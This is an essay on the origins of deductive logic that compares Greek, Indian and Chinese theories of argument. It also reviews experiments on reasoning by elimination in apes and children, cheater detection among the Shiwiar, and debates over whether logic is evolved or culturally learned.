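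Where we would say "All B are A", Aristotle wrote "A belongs to every B". One of his own examples, from the *Posterior Analytics*, is about vines:

| Part | With letters | With terms |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | A belongs to every B. | Shedding leaves belongs to every broad-leaved plant. |
| Premise | B belongs to every C. | Being broad-leaved belongs to every vine. |
| Conclusion | A belongs to every C. | Shedding leaves belongs to every vine. |

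B is the middle term, which connects the other two and then drops out. Aristotle called a syllogism like this "perfect", because a listener needs nothing more to see that the conclusion follows. He proved that less obvious arguments are valid by turning them into perfect ones. For example, suppose that feathers belong to no bat and that feathers belong to every owl. To show that no owl is a bat, he would reason like this:

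1. Feathers belong to no bat, so being a bat belongs to nothing that has feathers.
2. Feathers belong to every owl.
3. So being a bat belongs to no owl.

The first step swaps the subject and predicate of one premise, and the result has a form that Aristotle counted as perfect: A belongs to no B, B belongs to every C, so A belongs to no C.

Aristotle used counterexamples to show that some pairs of premises don't settle how two terms are related. Suppose that A belongs to every B and B belongs to no C. For example, animal belongs to every man and man belongs to no horse, and every horse is an animal. If we replace "horse" with "stone", the premises are still true, but no stone is an animal. So premises of this form don't settle whether A belongs to C.

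Aristotle also pointed out that false premises can lead to a true conclusion. If animal belongs to every stone, and stone belongs to every man, then animal belongs to every man. This argument is useful only for studying whether a conclusion follows, separately from whether the premises are true, since nobody would use it to convince anyone that men are animals. Alexander of Aphrodisias, who wrote commentaries on Aristotle around AD 200, made this explicit when he explained that logicians use letters to show that a conclusion depends on how the premises are arranged and not on their content (quoted in Balcerowicz, *Implications of the Buddhist-Jaina Dispute*).

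However, in the *Posterior Analytics*, which is about scientific knowledge, Aristotle required premises to be true and to explain the conclusion. Dutilh Novaes therefore treats his theory of science as an exception to belief-bracketing. Aristotle had separate theories of what follows from premises and what gives us knowledge, so an argument could be valid without giving knowledge.

### Fire on the hill

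From around the fifth century BC, Indian writings describe public exchanges between religious teachers and their rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic in Classical Indian Philosophy* (2011), few of these exchanges contain what we would call arguments. In a typical one, the Buddha faces an adversary who eventually surrenders. Listeners judged an answer by how persuasive or authoritative it sounded. Experts also met in assemblies to decide legal, administrative and religious matters, and their vocabulary included many terms that philosophers later used for debate.

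The *Kathāvatthu*, from around the third century BC, is closer to logic. Its author, a Buddhist of the Theravāda school, refutes some two hundred views held by other schools. Ganeri's *Argumentation, Dialogue and the Kathāvatthu* describes it as a book about method, which taught Buddhists how to discuss a disputed doctrine critically. In one exchange, the Theravādin asks whether the soul is known truly and ultimately, and his opponent says yes. He then asks whether it is known in the same way as any other ultimate fact, and the opponent says no. The Theravādin declares him refuted, because anyone who says yes to the first question ought to say yes to the second.

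If we write p for the first statement and q for the second, the opponent has accepted p and denied q, while the Theravādin insists that if p then q, and these three can't all be true. Socrates' refutations are similar in structure, except that Socrates gets his opponent to agree to every premise. Here the opponent never agrees to "if p then q", so he could escape by denying it. The same pattern recurs with other subjects throughout the opening chapter, so the author must have recognised it as a pattern, although he never stated the rule in general terms.

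Matilal, in *Character of Logic in India*, traces Indian theories of inference to early debating manuals, whose authors tried to separate good patterns of argument from bad ones. The earliest known example of the standard five-part argument is in a medical text, the *Caraka-saṃhitā*, from around the first century AD. The *Nyāya-sūtra*, the founding text of the Nyāya school of philosophy, also gives the argument five parts. Later writers' stock example is about a fire on a hill:

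| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Proposition | There is fire on the hill. |
| Reason | Because there is smoke on it. |
| Example | Wherever there is smoke there is fire, as in a kitchen. |
| Application | There is smoke of this kind on the hill. |
| Conclusion | So there is fire on the hill. |

Aristotle would have needed only the smoke on the hill, the general rule and the conclusion. In the Indian version, the speaker first states what they intend to prove, as a debater would, and includes a familiar case that the listener can check.

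The earliest Indian versions had an example but no general rule. The *Caraka-saṃhitā* argues that the soul is eternal because nothing produced it, just as nothing produced space, which is eternal. This argument from analogy isn't valid, because something else that nothing produced might still come to an end. Later authors saw the weakness. A Buddhist treatise on debate that survives only in Chinese rejects a similar analogy between sound and a clay pot. It instead recommends a valid argument with a general rule: eternal things do not arise through effort, but sound does, so sound is not eternal.

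The same author lists three conditions that a good reason has to meet, and the smoke on the hill meets all of them:

- The reason must be true of the subject, so there must be smoke on the hill.
- It must occur in similar cases, and there is also smoke in the kitchen, where there is fire.
- It must be absent from dissimilar cases, and there is no smoke on a lake, where there is no fire.

"Because there are trees on it" would fail the third condition, since many hills have trees and no fire.

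Dignāga, a Buddhist philosopher of the fifth or sixth century, worked out every way in which a reason can occur in similar and dissimilar cases. There are nine, and only two of them make a good argument:

| Similar cases that have the reason | No dissimilar case has it | Some dissimilar cases have it | All dissimilar cases have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Some | Good | Bad | Bad |
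| None | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Smoke belongs in the second row, because a red-hot iron ball contains fire but gives off no smoke. The third row covers arguments like one made by some of Dignāga's opponents, that sound is eternal because it is audible and whatever is audible is eternal. This is valid by Aristotle's standards, and a modern logician would object to the premise, but Dignāga counted it as a bad argument. Only sounds are audible, so nobody could support the rule independently by pointing to something else that was both audible and eternal.

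Dignāga required more of an argument than deductive validity, and scholars disagree about why. Some think he wanted a theory of induction, or of reasoning that new information can overturn, because he required examples and a purely deductive argument doesn't need them. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* replies that every argument he accepted was deductively valid, and that he had good reason to exclude valid arguments that could persuade nobody.

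### The Later Mohists and Chinese Buddhist logic

Harbsmeier (1998), in *Science and Civilisation in China*, is the standard history of logic in China. *Logic in China* reports that he dates the "only really productive period" of the native tradition to between about 550 BC and AD 100. The Later Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mozi, produced the best-known work of this period around 300 BC, writing about *bian*, or disputation. For them, a disputation is a contest between a claim and its denial. If one person says an animal is an ox and another says it is not, they can't both be right, and the one whose claim fits the facts wins. If one person calls it a dog and the other calls it a puppy, they are not disputing, because both may be right.

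The Later Mohists also examined how one sentence supports another. For example, a white horse is a horse, so riding a white horse is riding a horse. They noticed that sentences of similar form don't always support the same kind of inference. A cart is made of wood, but riding in a cart is not "riding wood". Likewise, they accepted that robbers are people but denied that killing robbers is killing people.

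By modern logic, the last of these is a mistake, because if all robbers are people, anyone who kills a robber kills a person. But the Mohists taught that we should care for all people, and they also accepted the execution of robbers. They may have understood "killing people" as something like "murder", in which case the inference does fail. Like Aristotle, the Mohists studied the relation between sentences, but he examined a few sentence forms that he could prove reliable, while they collected cases in which similar sentences are unreliable. The Mohist school died out after China's unification in 221 BC, and few people read its works on disputation until modern times.

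Logic returned to China with Buddhism. Chinese translators had worked on Indian texts about argument by the late fifth century, and around 647 the monk Xuanzang translated an introduction to logic by a pupil of Dignāga. Zamorski, in *The Problem of Self-Refuting Statements in Chinese Buddhist Logic*, dates the systematic study of Indian Buddhist logic in China to this translation.

Aristotle's logic reached China much later, in 1631, when a Chinese version of his *Categories* by the scholar-official Li Zhizao and the Portuguese Jesuit Francisco Furtado appeared with a commentary from the Jesuit college at Coimbra. The *Categories* sorts the things we can say about a subject, such as what it is, how large it is and where it is. It does not cover syllogisms, and the Chinese version had few readers. In 1683 another Jesuit, Ferdinand Verbiest, offered the Kangxi emperor a larger work that included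 the syllogism, but the emperor would not have it printed.

Mercier finds very elaborate argumentation in Chinese culture, and he calls it oversimplified to conclude from this history, as some scholars have, that Chinese thinkers did not argue much. According to Boltz's summary in *Logic, Language, and Grammar in Early China*, Harbsmeier holds that logic is fundamentally the same in China and the West, and that the differences lie in how people expressed it and in what the surviving texts happen to be about. Psychologists have also compared how East Asians and Westerners reason today, but that is a separate question from who wrote theories of logic.

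### Arguments from false premises

Matilal and Harbsmeier both report that the Indian Buddhist and Chinese traditions did not count an argument from false premises as a good argument, while Greek logicians came to treat whether a conclusion follows and whether the premises are true as separate questions. This difference bears directly on the villagers' answers. An Aristotelian could accept the argument about blue cows made of stone as valid, but it fails Dignāga's conditions because cows are not blue, so the reason is not true of its subject.

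Indian logicians counted inference as a means of gaining knowledge, alongside perception. Dignāga called reasoning in one's own head "inference for oneself" and a spoken argument "inference for another", so an argument was supposed to give the listener knowledge that the speaker already had. An argument with a false premise can't do that, even if the conclusion follows from it. This interest in knowledge led Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of the seventh century, to ask how anyone could know the general rule that an inference relies on. For example, never having seen smoke without fire does not guarantee that nobody ever will.

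Indian philosophers could nevertheless reason from statements they did not believe. Nāgārjuna, a Buddhist of the second century, argued against opponents who claimed that fire illuminates itself just as it illuminates other things. He objected that fire would then also burn itself, just as it burns other things. He did not believe their claim and assumed it only to show that it had an absurd consequence. Indian logicians called this form of argument *prasaṅga*. They set belief aside when refuting someone, but did not make this part of their general standard for a good argument.

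The Greek side was not uniform either, since Aristotle required true premises in science. The difference is that he also wrote a separate theory of what follows from any premises, which later logicians in Europe and the Islamic world inherited. Medieval European universities trained students to set aside their beliefs through a kind of disputation in which one student accepted a false statement and then had to answer every question consistently with it.

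### The Prover and the Skeptic

Dutilh Novaes offers an explanation of why deduction has the three marks described at the start, which are necessity, perspicuity and belief-bracketing. She imagines a conversation between two people. The Prover wants to establish a conclusion, and the Skeptic won't accept it without a fight. They have opposite aims, but they also cooperate, because both want to find out whether the conclusion follows. The conversation goes like this:

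1. The Prover asks the Skeptic to grant some premises.
2. The Prover puts forward a statement that is supposed to follow from them.
3. The Skeptic looks for a counterexample, or asks for an explanation if the step is too big.
4. They repeat this until the Prover reaches the conclusion or gets stuck.

Each mark of deduction solves a problem that would otherwise spoil the conversation:

| Mark | What the Skeptic does | Problem it solves |
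|---|---|---|
| Belief-bracketing | Grants premises for the sake of argument | People who disagree about the premises could not begin |
| Necessity | Offers counterexamples | New information could undo the Prover's success |
| Perspicuity | Asks for smaller steps | The Prover could jump from the axioms to a theorem that nobody understands |

If no step has a counterexample, the Prover has a winning strategy, a way to succeed whatever the Skeptic does. Perspicuity, the clarity of each step, can't come from rivalry, because a Prover who only wanted to win would take the biggest steps possible. Dutilh Novaes attributes it to the cooperative side of the conversation, where the Prover tries to explain the conclusion as well as force the Skeptic to accept it.

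Setting aside your own beliefs to reason from a claim is easier with two people. Students often find proofs by contradiction uncomfortable because they have to assume the claim they are trying to disprove. In a debate, one person can hold the claim while the other works out what follows from it, so neither has to pretend to believe it.

Modern proofs usually have one author and no interruptions. Dutilh Novaes explains that mathematicians have internalised the Skeptic. The author of a written proof has to anticipate the kind of objections that the boy in Plato's *Meno* can raise aloud. The Skeptic's search for counterexamples has become the rule that every step must follow necessarily, and the Skeptic's requests for explanation have become the expectation that a proof should be detailed enough for its readers. In *The phylogeny and ontogeny of deductive reasoning*, she proposed that necessity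 has a similar history, beginning as a way to beat an opponent and only later becoming part of what deduction is.

Dutilh Novaes thinks that philosophers gradually forgot that logic began as rules for a kind of conversation. *Every proof is (and isn't) a dialogue*, a set of slides on her theory, quotes Descartes, who dismissed the logic taught in the schools as a "dialectic" for explaining to others what one already knows. He wanted a logic that would help a person discover truths. Once people thought of logic as a guide for a solitary thinker, they could easily move to Kant's view that logic describes the rules of thought itself. If she is right, psychologists who expected everyone to reason by textbook logic mistook the rules of a specialised conversation for how the mind works.

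### How well does the dialogue explain deduction?

A reader of Dutilh Novaes's 2015 précis asked whether it was a theory of where proof came from or of what proof is. If it is about origins, it needs historical evidence, and even a true history may tell us little about proofs today. If it is about the nature of proof, then "a proof is a dialogue" is literally false, and "it helps to think of a proof as a dialogue" is a rather weak claim. Dutilh Novaes replied that origins influence what a thing becomes, and that a proof both is and is not a dialogue, since it keeps some features of one. Her reply works best for perspicuity, because whether a step is small enough depends on who is reading the proof. It works less well for necessity, because an engineer working alone also has reason to want a calculation that can't go from true figures to a false result.

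Another reader objected that debaters already need the idea of truth, since granting a premise for the sake of argument means treating it as true. This seems right, but it does little to weaken her account, because an understanding of truth can be one of the precursors from which she thinks deduction grew.

Reviewers of her book were mostly favourable but raised further difficulties. Stovall, in *Deduction as a dialogical device*, points out that her account leaves open whether other forms of reasoning, such as induction and analogy, might be explained in a similar way. If they can be, then dialogue doesn't explain why one tradition chose necessity. Shapiro notes that philosophers who derive logic from the rules of dialogue have ended up with different logics. Paul Lorenzen arrived at intuitionistic logic, which rejects some classical proofs by contradiction, while Robert Brandom arrived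 at classical logic. The result therefore depends on the details of the dialogue, and a theorist could choose details that produce a logic they already have in mind.

Mendonça (2021), in *Book Review*, questions her view that a valid argument gives us no new information because the premises already contain the conclusion. He replies that when we discover that an argument is valid, we learn how its sentences are related. Peregrin (2022), in *Book Review*, finds the case for the dialogical roots of deduction persuasive but thinks she exaggerates her disagreement with Mercier and Sperber. They hold that the ability to argue is a genetic adaptation, while she regards deduction as a cognitive gadget, passed on through social learning. Peregrin observes that both sides deny that deduction itself is an adaptation.

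India is the hardest test of the idea that debate produces necessity and belief-bracketing, because Indian debaters should then have arrived at both. Mendonça reports her explanation that ancient Indian and Chinese societies did not encourage oppositional argument as Greece did. This fits the early Buddhist exchanges, in which the opponent mostly gives in, but not the later period. The *Nyāya-sūtra* lists 22 mistakes that lose a debate and 24 kinds of faulty reply, which suggests that people were arguing to win. She accepts in her book that debate was very important in both places, especially India.

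Debate alone therefore can't explain the separation of validity from truth. Greek mathematics may also have been needed, since geometers had long worked out the consequences of assumptions, including false ones in proofs by contradiction. But mathematics alone isn't enough either, because the Chinese mathematician Liu Hui carefully justified his methods in the third century AD without founding a general theory of validity. Perhaps the Greek development needed both debate and mathematics, but with only one case to study, historians can't tell which circumstances were necessary.

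### One invention or several?

The record gives better evidence about theories of argument in general, because there are several to compare. Greeks, Indians and Chinese all wrote about how to tell a good argument from a bad one, and in each place rival schools competed for followers or influence. People who argue in public with strangers need rules for deciding who has won, so similar pressures probably led to similar projects.

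There are fewer independent cases than there seem to be, because Chinese Buddhist logic came from India. Greeks and Indians were also in contact after Alexander's invasion in the fourth century BC, and in the Buddhist *Milinda-pañha* a Greek king questions a monk. But the Indian five-part argument, which opens with a proposition and includes a familiar example, doesn't look like a borrowing from Aristotle, and the early Indian forms were analogies. The Later Mohists almost certainly worked without Greek or Indian help.

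This history also weakens the idea that the alphabet gave people logic. The Mohists wrote in Chinese characters. According to Buddhist tradition, monks passed on their canon by recitation until the first century BC, about two centuries after the likely date of the *Kathāvatthu*. If so, people could develop and memorise standard patterns of refutation without writing them down.

A general theory of validity that ignores whether the premises are true looks much rarer. Luria's puzzle about the bears depends on separating validity from truth, and a logician of Dignāga's school would have objected to it. He would have asked for another place in the far north, besides Novaya Zemlya, where people had seen that the bears were white. The villager, who had seen only a black bear, couldn't have named such a place or checked the general rule. He had no theory of argument, but he refused to accept a stranger's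 unsupported rule, and trained logicians in India had made a similar refusal part of their theory.

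## Which logical abilities come without teaching, and does evolution or culture explain the rest?

The Greeks who worked out rules of inference also wondered whether animals follow them. Chrysippus, a Stoic logician of the third century BC, described a dog that chases a rabbit to a three-way fork. The dog sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It seems to have reasoned "A or B or C; not A; not B; so C", but Chrysippus eventually decided that it was doing something simpler.

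Psychologists have looked for reasoning by elimination, which logicians call the disjunctive syllogism, in apes, babies and preschool children, who can't have learned it in school. Children might still have picked it up from adults' talk, so apes are a better test of whether it develops without teaching.

### Apes, children and cups

In *Inferences about the location of food in the great apes*, the psychologist Josep Call tested 12 chimpanzees, 8 gorillas, 6 orangutans and 4 bonobos. He hid food in one of two cups, then let the apes look inside a cup or shook it so they could listen for a rattle. Even when he let them look only inside the empty cup, or shook only that cup and it made no sound, the apes as a group chose the other cup.

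An ape could pass this test just by avoiding a cup it had seen was empty. In *Inferences by exclusion in the great apes*, Call therefore hid a banana under one container and a grape under another. He then removed one fruit, showed it to the ape and threw it away. The apes preferred the container that still had food in it, although they had never seen either container empty.

In *The "avoid the empty cup" hypothesis*, Call (2022) used three cups to address the same worry. He put two of them behind a barrier, hid food in one of those two, and then showed the apes which one was empty. If the apes had merely avoided the empty cup, they would have chosen the other two equally often, but they preferred the one that had been behind the barrier.

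Another explanation, which Engelmann, Haux and colleagues (2023) call "maybe A, maybe B" in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?*, could also account for all these results. On this account, the ape thinks that the food might be in cup A and might be in cup B, but doesn't connect the two possibilities. After learning that A is empty, it tries B because B is still a "maybe", without concluding that the food must be there. With only two possible places, this ape would behave the same as one that reasons logically.

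Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey found a way to separate them in a 2016 experiment with children. They hid one reward in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, and then showed the child that A was empty. B now holds a reward for certain, while C and D each have an even chance. How often a subject picks B depends on how it thinks about the cups:

| What the subject does | How often it picks B |
|---|---|
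| Works out that B must hold a reward | Nearly always |
| Guesses one place in each pair, and changes a guess that turns out wrong | Half the time |
| Treats B, C and D as three separate maybes | A third of the time |

Children aged three to five mostly picked B. Children aged two and a half spread their choices over the three remaining cups, even though they had passed the two-cup version. So a child can pass the two-cup test, which apes pass reliably, without reasoning by elimination.

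Shalini Gautam and colleagues objected in 2021 that opening cup A may simply draw a child's attention to the pair A and B. In their version, the experimenter showed that A held a reward and threw it away. B must then be empty, so the child should turn to C or D. A child merely drawn to the first pair would wrongly choose from it. In this study, children from two and a half upwards passed the original version, but only the five-year-olds also passed the new one.

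The new version may be harder because it requires a different inference, not because it demands more attention. Elimination means inferring "B" from "A or B" and "not A". The new task requires inferring "not B" from "not both A and B" and "A". Three-year-olds who can make the first inference but not the second would produce the results that Gautam and colleagues found. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that three-year-olds can't reason by elimination, though the conflicting results for the youngest children make it hard to say at what age children start to do so.

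Engelmann and colleagues gave tests of this kind to 16 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. The chimpanzees did well with two cups. In a test with three cups, the experimenter hid food under a cup that stood alone and also under one of a pair. Choosing the single cup guaranteed food, but the chimpanzees chose it no more often than they would have by picking a side at random. In the four-cup test, they picked the logically correct option more often than in a control condition without pairs. That isn't enough to show deduction, because guessing one place in each pair already raises the success rate from a third to a half (see the table). Engelmann and colleagues concluded that explanations without deduction fit their results best.

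In another study, three olive baboons passed the original four-cup test but failed Gautam's version. There is therefore good evidence that apes and monkeys can use the absence of food in one place as a reason to look in another, but weak evidence that they distinguish what must be true from what might be true.

### What surprises a baby

Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues reported in 2018 that babies as young as 12 months might reason by elimination. Babies look longer at things they don't expect. The researchers hid two objects, such as a dinosaur and a flower, in different places, then showed the babies that one place held the dinosaur. When the researchers uncovered the other place, the babies looked longer if it also held a dinosaur than if it held the flower. This is what we would expect if the babies had reasoned that the object still hidden was either the dinosaur or the flower,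 was not the dinosaur, and so was the flower.

Engelmann and colleagues mention two simpler explanations. The baby may guess which object is where and correct the guess when it proves wrong. Or the baby may just keep track of the objects and look longer because a dinosaur it has located in one place has turned up in another. Neither explanation requires the baby to understand "or" or "not".

If the babies reasoned by elimination, it is odd that children a year and a half older failed with four cups. Perhaps the babies did something simpler. But choosing a cup also requires a child to remember four places and resist grabbing the nearest one, and small children are bad at both. An expectation strong enough to affect how long a baby looks may also be too weak to guide a toddler's choice. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, so the baby study is suggestive evidence at most.

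### Spotting cheats in the Amazon

Reasoning with "if" is harder to test without words. In *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002) gave a form of Wason's card task to the Shiwiar, who live by hunting, fishing and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon, in villages that no road reaches. The 21 participants were everyone in the village who was willing.

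The researchers redesigned the task so that nobody had to read. Each card had two photographs behind little doors. The experimenter opened one door and asked whether the person needed to see the other photograph to know if the card broke a rule. A tape recording in Shiwiar gave the instructions, and each rule came with a story. There were three rules:

- If you eat mongongo nut, which the story described as an aphrodisiac, you must have a tattoo on your chest, which marks married people.
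- If you give me a basket of fish, you may use my motorboat.
- If there is a green butterfly in the top picture, there is a red flower in the bottom one.

The first two rules offer a benefit in return for meeting a requirement, so someone can cheat on them. Sugiyama and colleagues predicted that people everywhere would be good at spotting cheats. Their argument was that trading favours pays only for those who can tell who takes without giving, so natural selection would have favoured a special ability to notice it. This table shows how many of the 21 villagers chose to look behind each kind of card:

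| What the open photograph showed | Nut and tattoo | Fish and motorboat |
|---|---|---|
| The person took the benefit | 18 | 18 |
| The person did not meet the requirement | 18 | 17 |
| The person met the requirement | 10 | 8 |
| The person did not take the benefit | 8 | 6 |

A cheat takes the benefit without meeting the requirement, so the cards that matter are in the top two rows. The villagers chose those cards 81 to 86 percent of the time, and Harvard undergraduates chose the equivalent cards 75 to 92 percent of the time. On the butterfly rule, only 3 of the 21 villagers (14 percent) picked the two correct cards and no others. Americans and Europeans do about as badly on rules like it.

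The villagers' results look weaker if we count only people who chose exactly the right pair, as 7 did for the tattoo rule and 10 for the motorboat rule. Only 3 did so for the butterfly rule, but in so small a group the difference between 3 and 7 could easily be chance. Sugiyama and colleagues attribute the extra choices to curiosity, and suggest that people learn in classrooms and courtrooms to ignore interesting but irrelevant information. This agrees with the earlier evidence that schools train pupils to stay within the terms of a question.

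Read strictly, the motorboat rule, "If you give me fish, you may use my boat", is broken only when someone gives the fish but can't use the boat. The villagers instead looked for people who used the boat without giving fish. Sugiyama and colleagues take this as proof that people look for cheats rather than breaches of logic. But people would normally understand the offer to mean "and otherwise you may not". On that reading, using the boat without giving fish breaks the rule, so the villagers' choices were also logically correct.

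Their success may not show an evolved ability, because every society has exchange, debts and resentment of people who don't pay, so a child anywhere could learn what cheating looks like. Sugiyama and colleagues reply that skills acquired through general learning vary a lot between cultures, and that people do as well with unfamiliar rules as with familiar ones. The point about unfamiliar rules is weak, because someone who has learned the general idea of a fair exchange can apply it to a new one. The point about variation is better, but it is less convincing if the relevant experience is the same everywhere.

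The study is more informative about teaching than about evolution. People with very little exposure to Western schooling can spot people who break a social rule, and they did no worse on the butterfly rule than 13- and 14-year-olds at a school in Quito, 12 percent of whom got it right. Checking a bare "if … then" rule seems difficult with or without an ordinary education.

### Can people reason without language?

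Some philosophers and linguists think that people reason in the sentences of their own language. If they are right, culture could affect how people reason, because children learn their language from the people around them. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, looked for a connection between language and logical reasoning in two ways.

They first scanned the brains of 29 adults from the Boston area. They located each person's language areas by finding the places that responded more to sentences than to strings of made-up words. Then 23 of the participants judged short arguments of two kinds:

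| Kind | Example | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | If a block is big, it isn't yellow. This one is big, so it isn't yellow. | If p then q; p; so q |
| Hard | If a block is big, it isn't yellow. This one is yellow, so it isn't big. | If p then q; not q; so not p |

Participants did worse and took longer on the hard arguments, but their language areas responded equally to both kinds. Some frontal and parietal areas outside the language system responded more to the hard ones. Half the arguments used nonsense words, such as "If the tep is ag", and the result was the same.

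This comparison removes anything the easy and hard arguments have in common. The language areas responded to both kinds about as strongly as to ordinary sentences. Kean and colleagues explain this by noting that people have to read an argument before judging it, which is surely true. But if language also contributed equally to the reasoning in both kinds, the comparison would not show it.

The other half of the study doesn't have this weakness. Kean and colleagues tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Neither could reliably tell who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". They had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another. For example, if 5 7 becomes 7 5 7 and 6 8 becomes 8 6 8, one possible rule is to copy the last number to the front. One man solved 19 of 25 rules and the other solved 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly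 from healthy people's scores at a similar age. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the men could also communicate the rules with gestures or sketches. Both scored well above the average for their age on a test of completing patterns of shapes.

The pattern test mixes deduction with induction, which is finding a rule from examples. The men did not do the syllogisms, because those were in words. So their results show that a person can find and apply abstract rules without working language, but only the scans bear directly on judging whether a conclusion follows.

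The study also can't show how anyone first learned to reason, as Kean and colleagues acknowledge. Both men spoke English into their forties before losing it, and a person might need conversation to acquire a skill but not to keep using it. The results do count against a literal version of Dutilh Novaes's idea that a lone reasoner carries on an inner debate between a Prover and a Skeptic, though not against her claim about where the skill came from. If the inner debate ran in words, harder deductions should probably have increased activity in the language areas.

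The existence of these brain areas doesn't show that they evolved for logic, either. Fluent readers also rely on dedicated brain mechanisms, and writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved mechanisms specifically for reading.

### Gadgets or instincts

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks people acquire much of the human mind the way they learn to read. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, Heyes (2019) argues that culture shapes "not just what we think but how we think it". A cognitive gadget is a mental mechanism that people inherit through social learning instead of genes. On her account, genes give human babies much the same equipment as baby chimpanzees, except that humans are friendlier, pay more attention to faces and voices, and have greater general powers of learning and self-control. Children use this equipment to build specialised mechanisms from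 what the people around them do and say. A gadget spreads when people who have it gain more pupils, even if they don't have more children.

Heyes proposes a test for whether an ability comes from genes or learning. If children develop an ability that their surroundings give them too little information to learn, genes must have supplied the rest. If their surroundings contain enough information, learning can explain the ability, and it should vary with people's opportunities to learn. Her examples of gadgets include language, imitation and causal reasoning. Dutilh Novaes extends the idea to deduction, which is natural because schools provide many examples of reasoning from stated premises and the habit varies with schooling.

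People mostly look for reasons to support what they already think, a tendency psychologists call the myside bias. Mercier and Sperber argue that this bias would be a design flaw if reasoning had evolved to help individuals reach the truth, but that it makes sense if reasoning evolved for argument, because an advocate should look for points on his own side. Listeners need to be more demanding so that they aren't taken in. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to reason poorly alone and much better in a discussion, where others can object to their one-sided arguments.

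The two theories lead to different expectations:

| Where to look | If reasoning is a gadget | If reasoning evolved for argument |
|---|---|---|
| Different cultures | Ability varies with what people have a chance to learn | People everywhere can give reasons and judge them |
| Growing up | Ability follows teaching and practice | Ability appears early, with little teaching |
| Alone or in a group | No particular expectation | People do better in discussion |

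Groups solve many reasoning problems better than individuals, but most of the subjects in these studies have been Western students. Castelain, Girotto and colleagues, in *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, found the same improvement in two studies with indigenous Maya in Guatemala. Mercier and colleagues also found it in Japan, where people are often said to avoid open disagreement. Castelain and colleagues argue, as Mercier and Sperber would, that the myside bias stops people from improving on their own answers, but that they can judge other people's arguments soundly and so benefit from hearing them.

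A group can do better through discussion only if its members recognise a good answer when someone offers it. The Maya studies are evidence that this ability doesn't depend on a modern Western education, but they are much weaker evidence that it evolved for argument. People in every known society argue about land, marriages and blame, so every child hears reasons given and challenged. By Heyes's test, that gives children plenty of information to learn the ability from. Mercier and Sperber predict the gains from discussion, but the gadget theory is also compatible with them.

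Counting is a useful comparison because number words clearly come from culture. *Diverse mathematical knowledge among indigenous Amazonians* (O'Shaughnessy, Cruz Cordero and colleagues, 2023) pools tests of 812 children and 332 adults among the Tsimane of Bolivia. The experimenter asked each person for a certain number of counters, up to eight. None of the 182 children without schooling had mastered counting, though most were only about five years old. Of the 96 adults without schooling, 58 percent had. Men, who do most of the trading, were more likely than women to have learned. Some villagers were better at 5 + 5 than at 4 + 1, because local goods mostly cost multiples of five bolivianos.

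People can acquire a cultural skill without going to school, so deduction could be cultural even if unschooled people can do it. The unschooled Brazilian adults in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* reasoned accurately once they imagined a distant planet. We can infer that school had not given them the ability, but they had grown up hearing stories and arguments and may have learned it from those.

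Sperber thinks "instinct or gadget" is a false choice. Heyes agrees that no trait comes purely from genes or purely from the environment, but Sperber objects that she still sorts mental skills into two kinds. He places them on a continuum, from skills that develop in much the same way whatever happens to a child to skills that depend heavily on circumstances. Genes may also make some things easier for a child to learn than others.

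He gives two ways in which evolved abilities and culture can combine. Culture can serve an evolved need, as in cooking. Cuisines differ enormously, but an evolved taste for certain foods influences all of them. Culture can also put an evolved ability to a new use, as in reading. A part of the visual system that helps people recognise the outlines of objects also turned out to be good at recognising letters, and scripts developed to suit it.

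Deduction, like reading, may put existing abilities to a new use. A person who has never heard of logic can follow "it isn't in this cup, so try that one", can tell when somebody has broken a bargain, and can see that an objection defeats a claim. A culture builds on these abilities when it trains its members to set aside whether the premises are true. Dutilh Novaes makes a similar point when she compares deduction to writing and looks for its precursors, so her theory depends less on Heyes's word "gadget" than it might seem.

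### What needs teaching

Simple inference needs no teaching. When one cup is empty, apes look in the other, and most three-year-olds in Mody and Carey's experiment chose the cup that had to hold the reward. Apes don't teach logic or debate, so neither the theory of gadgets nor the theory of argument is needed to explain their choices. It is much less certain that evolution supplied anything as specific as "or" and "not", since guessing and revising explain most of the results from apes and babies.

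The evidence favours Mercier and Sperber's claim that people with very different upbringings can judge the reasons others give them. It doesn't settle the claim that matters most to their theory, that natural selection produced this ability for the purpose of argument. The experiment that would best distinguish the theories would need children who had never heard a disagreement, and there are none.

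The case for culture is strongest for formal deduction. People's readiness to reason from a stranger's premise varies with schooling, and a general theory of validity that ignores whether the premises are true seems to have been rare. But the evidence supports a weaker claim than Heyes would make. She describes gadgets as mechanisms that children build gradually, over many interactions with other people, whereas the adults in Brazil needed only a remark about a distant planet to start reasoning from such premises. For short syllogisms, school probably teaches people when to use an ability they already have. "Gadget" fits long proofs better, since they take years to learn and nobody has found untaught people producing them.

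## Do East Asians and Westerners treat contradiction and argument differently?

If school mostly teaches people when to reason from stated premises, equally educated people in different countries should do it about equally often. But the American psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues compared university students in the United States with students from China, Taiwan and Korea, and concluded that East Asians rely less on formal logic and tolerate contradictions more readily. All these students had finished secondary school, so a difference between them would have to come from something else in their cultures.

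### Holistic and analytic thought

Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Systems of Thought*, call Western thought "analytic" and East Asian thought "holistic". An analytic thinker singles out an object, puts it in a category, and explains its behaviour by rules about the category, including the rules of formal logic. A holistic thinker pays attention to the whole situation, relies more on experience than on abstract rules, and looks for a "Middle Way" between opposed claims. Aristotle, for example, thought that a stone falls because it has the property of gravity and wood floats because it has the property of levity. Chinese thinkers looked at an object's surroundings, which Nisbett and colleagues say helped them understand magnetism and the tides.

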